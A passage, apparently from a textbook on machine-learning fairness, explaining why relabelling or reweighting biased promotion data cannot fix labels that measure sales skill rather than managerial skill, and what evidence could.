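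Relabelling at random, as in the Adult experiment, gives women the same promotion rate as men at both companies, so an auditor who checks only the rates will approve. But the labels are still biased. Because the procedure uses no information about who deserves promotion, most of the additional promotions (about 99 of 126) go to women who would manage badly.

None of the repairs does better than promoting 70% of good managers and 30% of bad ones. Even when these rates are the same for men and women, a company that follows the labels passes over 90 good managers of each sex and promotes 210 bad ones, because skill at selling is different from skill at managing. Neither fairer raters nor any method that treats sales or promotions as a distorted version of the right answer can fix this. The company needs some evidence about managing, such as how a team performs while the candidate leads it for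 a trial period.

That evidence may bring back the error the company has just removed. If supervisors judge the trial, their prejudice can enter the new label, as it did with ratings of potential. Measuring the team's sales would avoid their judgment, but the comparison would be fair only if the company gives women's teams accounts as good as the men's.
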